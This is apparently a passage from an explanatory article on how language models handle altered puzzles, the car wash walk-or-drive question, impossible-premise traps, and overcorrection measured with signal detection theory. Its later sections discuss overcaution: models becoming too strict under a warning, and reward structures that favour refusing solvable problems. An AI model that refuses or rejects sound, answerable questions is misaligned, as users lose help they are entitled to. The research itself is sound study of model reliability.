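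One question describes a patient with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain never forms, who takes blood thinners and has become less alert. Reduced alertness in someone on blood thinners usually calls for a CT scan of the head to check for bleeding in the brain, but the expected answer here is to gather more information. In another question, someone has measured the patient's blood pressure on the forehead. OpenAI's o1 wrongly gave the routine answer, which is to check the reading again, while the newer GPT-5.1 correctly identified the forehead as an invalid place to measure blood pressure.

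These questions resemble altered problems, but they aren't based on a famous text. A model that orders the scan is repeating a pattern found in thousands of medical cases rather than the answer to one well-known riddle.

The researchers ran each model 15 times, with reasoning models at their highest setting, and recruited five physicians for comparison. The physicians averaged 66%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 75%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest among the models, at 75.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast also did not differ significantly from the physicians. Models without reasoning training did poorly.

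The prompts asked all the models to reason step by step, so the conventional models could write out their working too. The reasoning models' advantage must therefore come from more than space to write, such as better use of that space or newer training in general. The study compared reasoning models with earlier or related conventional models and did not isolate the effect of the thinking setting.

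Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 11 of them and reliably wrong on 5. The researchers take this as evidence that strong models can avoid some human fixations. However, the comparison favors the models because the researchers chose questions that most of the physicians had missed. With only five physicians, some of those misses will be due to bad luck.

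The models may also have been helped by the option to seek more information, which 53 of the questions include. A cautious model that tends to choose this option would do well wherever it is correct, even if it missed the decisive detail. Pairing each question with an ordinary version, in which the routine response is right, would show how much of the score comes from caution.

### The car wash question

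In February 2026, a question that was not adapted from a famous puzzle or dilemma began to circulate on social media. The user wants to get a car washed at a place 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive.

The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. All four chatbots in the original post, from February 15, recommended walking. Four days later, Wunderlich published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for the AI company Opper. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning.

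On a single attempt, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive, which is the right answer. Over ten attempts, only five models chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok 4. GPT-5 chose it seven times out of ten, and 33 models never did, including the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In a survey of 10,000 people, 71.5% chose to drive.

In most of the wrong answers, the models pointed out that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. These can't strictly be recitation errors, because there was no well-known puzzle for the models to remember. They look more like the looser association in cpldcpu's river-crossing prompts, where a boat and an animal were enough to set off a long plan. Here a short distance and a choice between walking and driving led the models to recommend walking. Some errors on altered riddles may have the same cause,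 which tests would miss if they counted every wrong answer as recitation.

The question is a little odd as a test of reasoning, because someone who sincerely asks whether to walk to a car wash probably has a reason to consider it, such as a car that is already there. This may explain some people's choice to walk, but probably not the answers of the models that wrote about fuel.

Wunderlich's results include three pairs of related models with and without reasoning training.

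| Model family (February 2026) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The Grok result is one of the closest to a test of thinking off and on in 2026, and the difference is too large to be chance. The other two differences could be chance, and they go in opposite directions. Sonar Pro's correct answers also had little to do with the car. The reasoning given was that walking burns calories, producing food uses energy, and driving 50 meters would therefore pollute less.

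Claude Sonnet 4.5 never got the question right. In one answer, it noted that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway" but then chose to walk, which resembles the reversals in reasoning traces.

### Prompts that make the model state its goal

If a model fails because it answers too soon, a prompt that makes it spell out the situation first might help in the same way as thinking mode. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February, with 20 attempts per prompt and a car wash 100 meters away. The model scored 0% on the plain question. Adding details about the user, including where the car was parked, raised the score to 30%. Telling the model instead to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order raised it to 85%, and doing both raised it to 95%.

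*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (March 2026), a follow-up study, used the structured prompt on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 attempts. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt like those companies use in their products, the model's accuracy fell to 0% with one such prompt and 30% with another, over 20 attempts each.

Stating the task first evidently makes the model more likely to recommend driving. Neither experiment shows that it makes the model better at recognizing when driving is the right answer, because it was right every time.

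### When walking is the right answer

A model that always recommended driving would get a perfect score on the car wash question. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a version in which the hidden requirement no longer applies. If the person wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, walking is fine. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and its main results come from models as they stood in July.

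The researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by only a word or two. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the better choice, because a person can carry a lamp. Human raters checked every pair before any model received it. Each model answered each version seven times, with its default reasoning settings.

| Solver (July 2026) | Right when the requirement applies | Right when it doesn't |
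|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% |

Every model did worse when the requirement was absent. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but it acted on one that didn't apply in 18% of attempts. DeepSeek-R1, the oldest reasoning model in the table, ranked second to its successor, V4 Pro, when both columns are weighted equally. The human figures slightly overstate human performance because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed.

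The models' remaining errors were mostly on questions like the original car wash question, where an object has to be at the destination. On average, models chose to drive only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car. GPT-5.4 got 47% of questions of this type right when the object did have to be there. The car wash question had been famous for months by then, so models may have learned its answer without learning the general principle.

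Li and colleagues also tested whether prompts could help. Telling four models to think step by step changed the balance between the two kinds of error by about one percentage point at most. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first left its accuracy about the same when the requirement applied and lowered its accuracy by 5 points when the requirement didn't apply. Some of these models already reason by default, which could be why telling them to reason added so little. The results still cast doubt on prompt studies that use only the car wash question.

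### Distance and model size in the car wash question

For seven models with downloadable weights, Li and colleagues measured the preference for walking directly. They made each model answer at once, with no reasoning trace, and calculated

> *s* = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive *s* means the model favors walking. The distance ranged from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both for the original trip and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

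In all seven models, the curve for the car wash had much the same shape as the curve for the coffee shop, and the need for the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. If a model took account of the need to bring the car, *s* would be negative at every distance, and the distance would hardly matter. Six of the models preferred to walk to a car wash 100 meters away under every wording, and switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

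The six included four Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the strength of the preference did not change steadily with size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B favored walking, while GPT-OSS-120B favored driving. The larger model got the right answer because it had a weaker tendency to favor walking in general, not because it responded differently to the need for the car. For coffee 10 meters away, its *s* was only 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favor of walking. The car wash lowered *s* by about 2.5 on average, which was enough to make it negative.

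GPT-OSS-120B's success also did not carry over to Wunderlich's test, where it chose to drive in only one of ten attempts. That test used a different wording, distance and answer format, and the model could reason before answering.

### Harder traps for newer models

The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested them in July on 1,145 questions that ask for a plan or calculation based on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car at a gas station. The questions surround the impossible step with numbers that encourage a model to calculate. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't supply the plan.

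| Model (July 2026) | Avoided the trap |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% |

Both new models improved on their predecessors, Claude by 10 points and GPT by 4. The low overall scores are weak evidence of how the models perform in everyday use, because the researchers gave draft questions to a strong reasoning model, kept the ones it got wrong, and rewrote the ones it got right to hide the trap better. They describe the test as a way to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often those weaknesses occur.

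Models often noticed the problem and carried on anyway, as reasoning models sometimes do with altered riddles. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86% of cases after recognizing a trap. That percentage leaves out the questions on which it recognized the trap and refused. Including them lowers it to roughly 60%.

The models usually had the knowledge they needed. The researchers took questions where four of the models had noticed the trap but complied, and asked only about the underlying fact. Each model gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. Accuracy on the full questions fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose. Gema and colleagues likewise found that models make mistakes when extra material looks like something to calculate with.

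A short instruction to check whether the task was possible substantially raised the scores of the two models tested with it. But every question in the set contains a trap, so a model that simply treated every question as a trap would improve just as much. The test also ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro below the much older R1, whereas Li and colleagues found V4 Pro the best of their ten models that same month, using a test that included questions without a hidden requirement.

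## When a genuine classic is taken for a trick question

A model could pass a test made up entirely of altered problems by assuming that every famous-looking problem contains a change, but it would then fail on the genuine classics. Given the standard Monty Hall problem, it might decide that the host opened a door at random, although the prompt says he knew where the car was. Given the standard trolley problem, it might answer that the workmen will hear the trolley and step aside. Treating an original problem as altered, or as a trick question, is overcorrection. A method that catches more changes may also cause more of these false alarms.

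### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well someone can detect a signal from how ready they are to report one. Let *H* be the share of altered problems that a model treats as altered, and *F* the share of original problems that it treats as altered. The theory assumes that each problem gives the model some amount of evidence of a change, and that the model reports a change when the evidence passes a threshold. The amounts form two bell curves of equal width, one for originals and one for altered problems. Then

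> *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
>
> *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two curves. Bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The model leans towards treating problems as originals when *c* is positive and as altered when *c* is negative.

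In this invented example, a researcher warns a model that a puzzle may contain a change.

| Invented case | *H* | *F* | z(*H*) | z(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.253 | −2.054 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| Warning | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.842 | −1.282 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

The model catches more changes with the warning, but its sensitivity falls slightly. The warning has mainly lowered the model's threshold for judging a problem to be altered. A test with only altered problems would show the 20-point improvement but not the fall in sensitivity.

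The warning's value depends on how common altered problems are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 famous-looking problems are altered. Without the warning, the model misses 4 changes and raises about 20 false alarms. With it, the model misses 2 changes and raises 99 false alarms. If both errors are equally bad, the warning helps only when more than 29% of the problems are altered.

### Literal readings of genuine riddles

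The riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues allows a rough version of this calculation for real models. Their altered riddles have no trick and should be read literally. Most of the originals need an inventive reading, so a model that reads one literally may be raising a false alarm. In the table, *H* is the share of altered riddles that a model read literally, and *F* is the same share for the originals.

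| Model | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 2.4% | 3.80 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.7% | 10.2% | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 2.7% | 1.59 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 15.8% | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.5% | 5.8% | 1.36 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.3% | 4.4% | 1.36 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 58.2% | 14.1% | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.2% | 2.3% | 1.23 | 1.38 |
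| GPT-5.4 | 31.6% | 7.2% | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Eight of the nine models are similarly good at telling altered riddles from originals, with sensitivities between 0.98 and 1.59, but their biases range from 0.32 to 1.38. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the altered riddles largely because it was more likely to read any riddle literally, including the originals. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read nearly all the altered riddles literally and almost none of the originals, so a model can notice changes without overcorrecting. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the nine models used thinking, although Google's documentation indicates that both Gemini models did. Even if they did, thinking alone can't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's result, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was no more sensitive than Haiku.

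These shares are regression estimates for a typical riddle, not raw percentages, and they are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus on the altered riddles runs from about 10% to 43%. Five of the 30 original riddles have literal answers. One asks how many bananas you can eat on an empty stomach, and the answer is one, because after that your stomach isn't empty. A solver who read every original as intended would give inventive answers to 83.3% of them. The nine models together did so for 82.7%, which suggests that false alarms were rare, although errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

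The human participants read 36.7% of the originals literally, probably because they failed to find the trick rather than because they suspected that someone had altered the riddles. Either mistake would lead to a literal answer.

### Claude's instruction to quote every premise

Anthropic tried to make Claude check for changes by adding an instruction to its system prompt, the text a company puts before each conversation in its app. Anthropic's *System prompts* reproduces the wording for each version. In the October 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic told the model to write out a familiar puzzle's constraints and support each with a quotation from the user's message. It added that Claude can "accidentally overlook minor changes to well-known puzzles". In the 2025 prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it told the model to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word before proceeding,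 "to confirm it's not dealing with a new variant".

In principle, this instruction should cause few false alarms, because neither prompt tells the model that a particular puzzle is likely to contain a change, and quoting a genuine classic reveals nothing unusual. But Anthropic gives no test results for the prompts. The instruction also applied only in Claude's web and mobile apps, so researchers who used Anthropic's API tested the model without it.

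Anthropic dropped the instruction from the Claude 4 prompts in May 2025. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison wondered whether the new models still needed it, and tested Claude Sonnet 4 with Goodside's surgeon riddle.

In the conversation without the instruction, which Willison posted as simonw (2025), Claude noted that the surgeon was male in this version but answered that the boy most likely had two fathers, one of whom had died in the crash. The prompt mentions no crash, so Claude must have taken that detail from the original riddle. When Willison asked why the surgeon couldn't just be the boy's dad, Claude agreed that he could and said it had been overcomplicating the riddle.

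In the other conversation, from simonw (2025), Willison added the Claude 3.7 instruction. Claude quoted the riddle and pointed out the "important modification", but still favored the explanation that the boy had two fathers. When Willison hinted that there was another possibility, Claude suggested that the surgeon was the boy's grandfather. After a second hint, it suggested that there were two different boys. A third hint told it to think step by step, and it then correctly answered that there was nothing to explain.

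This doesn't show that the instruction made Claude worse. Willison ran each conversation once, and his follow-up question in the first one gave away the answer. The number of tokens Claude used roughly matches the length of its visible replies, so thinking was probably off. Both conversations used an altered riddle, so they provide no evidence about mistaking a genuine riddle for an altered one.

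These conversations show that a model can notice a change and still look for a trick. A grader who counted any mention of the change would mark the second conversation as a success, but one who looked at the answer would mark it as a failure. A study of overcorrection has to choose between these grading rules before it can calculate *H*.

### Warnings that make a model too strict

The closest thing to a measured rate of overcorrection comes from RoR-Bench's warning to take each problem literally. The warning's average effect was small, but it differed greatly between some models. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when Yan and colleagues added the warning.

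| Model | Originals | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4 | +6.6 |
| o1 | +0.1 | +11.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.5 | +8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.4 | +3.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | −4.9 | +8.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | −0.8 | +4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking off | −11.9 | +6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking on | −2.5 | +3.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | −37.5 | +11.0 |

Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the originals fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues read the replies and found that models often became too strict about a problem's wording. In their example, a stranger proposes a game in which you and she each show one side of a coin. She pays you 3 yuan for two heads and 1 yuan for two tails, and you pay her 2 yuan if the coins differ. The question is whether the game is fair. It isn't, because if she shows heads three times in eight, she wins an eighth of a yuan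 per round on average whatever you do. Gemini replied that the answer depended on the definition of "fair" and wrongly claimed that fairness was not the question.

That reply is one example. Accuracy fell by 37.5 points, but Yan and colleagues did not count how many of the new errors came from excessive strictness.

The reasoning models lost little or nothing on the originals, but in three of the four related pairs the reasoning version also gained less on the altered problems. R1 and the two models with thinking on may have responded less to the warning, rather than become better at telling the two kinds of problem apart. Only o1 gained more than its counterpart and lost nothing on the originals.

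The shift in bias is clearer on the image problems, where the warning made GPT-4.5 more likely to reject the famous answer whether or not it was right. With the warning, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 40.7% on the altered versions and fell from 91.2% to 77.2% on the originals. Most of these questions have two possible answers, so a wrong answer to an original is usually the one that would be right for the altered version. If every error is counted that way, *d′* barely changes (0.44 without the warning and 0.51 with it), while *c* falls from 1.14 to 0.49.

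### Training models to say "I don't know"

Developers can also change the training. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using mathematics problems with no determinate answer. They gave four small open models reasoning training on about 40,000 competition problems, then repeated the training with some of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

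In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the question is which number was erased. The answer is 7, from the numbers 1 to 69. The unanswerable version leaves out "starting with 1", so the erased number could also be 37, from the numbers 27 to 44. After ordinary reasoning training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training that included unanswerable problems, the same model replied that it didn't know.

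Ordinary reasoning training made refusals rarer in all four models. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The training never rewarded refusals, and it worsened a weakness the model already had.

This suggests that reasoning training by itself discourages one form of overcorrection, because a model that rarely labels any problem unanswerable will rarely mislabel a sound one. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports a related result, that reasoning models often identified a missing premise early but kept re-examining the question instead of committing to that judgment. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a bias against labeling questions unanswerable than poor sensitivity to missing premises.

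The table compares ordinary reasoning training with mixed training, in which Shi and colleagues made 10% of the problems unanswerable. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary training first. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and AMC23 has 40 problems from an American high school competition.

| Model | Refusals on unanswerable word problems | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
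| Qwen2.5 7B | 1%, then 81% | 90%, then 88% | 55%, then 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8%, then 85% | 90%, then 85% | 57%, then 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0%, then 79% | 83%, then 79% | 15%, then 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0%, then 4% | 80%, then 80% | 57%, then 47% |

Each model lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy, averaged over five sets of solvable problems. Most models lost more when half the training problems were unanswerable. With that mix, Qwen2.5 7B fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama from 36% to 25%.

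Shi and colleagues report only the models' accuracy on the solvable problems, not how often the models wrongly refused them, so these losses don't measure false alarms. The smallest model refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, so it probably refused very few solvable ones, yet it lost 10 points on AMC23. Most of that loss must have had another cause, such as having fewer solvable problems to learn from, or chance on such a small test.

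The reward may still encourage false alarms on hard problems, because refusing a solvable problem earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives a problem a probability *q* of being unanswerable, and has a probability *s* of solving it if it isn't. Refusing earns *q* on average and answering earns (1 − *q*)*s*, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever *q* is greater than *s* / (1 + *s*). That threshold is about 47% if *s* is 0.9, but 20% for a harder problem where *s* is 0.25. Penalizing false refusals would raise both thresholds.

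The training data may have contributed too. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers judged about 87% of a sample to be sound. If a version still had an answer, training on it would have rewarded the model for refusing a solvable problem.

Shi and colleagues also tested the models on factual questions that nobody could answer, such as where all aliens are. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused 99% of these after the mixed training, compared with 9% after ordinary reasoning training. They take this as evidence that the model had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But they tested no answerable factual questions, so a model that refused almost every factual question would have scored just as well.

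### What accuracy on the originals can show

Reasoning models have generally done better than other models on original problems, whereas they should do worse if reasoning training caused widespread overcorrection. On Unpuzzles, o3 missed 12.4% of the originals and GPT-4o missed 24.7%. So o3 answered at most 12.4% of the originals wrongly because it mistook them for trick questions.

Within that limit, accuracy can't show how often a model makes false alarms, because a model can miss an original for other reasons. The problem may be too hard for it, or it may make an arithmetic mistake or give a reasonable answer that isn't in the key. Suppose a model without reasoning training misses 25 of 100 originals, 24 because they are hard and one through a false alarm. Suppose a reasoning model misses only 13, five because they are hard and eight through false alarms. The reasoning model's accuracy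 would be 12 points higher even though it made eight times as many false alarms.

A false alarm can also leave accuracy unchanged, since a model might write at length about a change that isn't there and still give the usual answer. Accuracy can't be measured on moral dilemmas. Researchers do record refusals on them, but refusals can have causes other than false alarms, such as content restrictions on violence.

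### A test that would measure it

No published study appears to measure how often reasoning models treat intact riddles or dilemmas as altered, although a figure in a longer paper would be easy to miss. The car wash study by Li and colleagues comes fairly close for everyday questions, because it counted how often models acted on a requirement that didn't apply. But the car wash question was famous by then, so models may have made some of those errors by reciting its answer.

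A direct test would give the same model original and altered problems in separate conversations, with thinking on and off, and with and without a warning. Graders who didn't know which settings were used would mark whether each reply to an original describes a change that isn't there, whether it rejects the usual answer as a trick, and whether it rejects a fact stated in the problem. They would mark the reasoning trace separately, since a model may consider a trick and rightly dismiss it. The originals should include dilemmas and little-known riddles, because a model may answer the most famous problems from memory without checking for changes.

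The test would also need more problems than most existing sets contain. If a model raises one false alarm on 50 originals, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 11%. Six false alarms on 300 originals is still a 2% rate, but the range narrows to about 0.7% to 4.3%. Running the same 50 riddles six times would not help as much, because a model that misreads a riddle once is likely to misread it again. If there are no false alarms, z(*F*) is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of problems, but then *d′* depends partly on how many problems they used.
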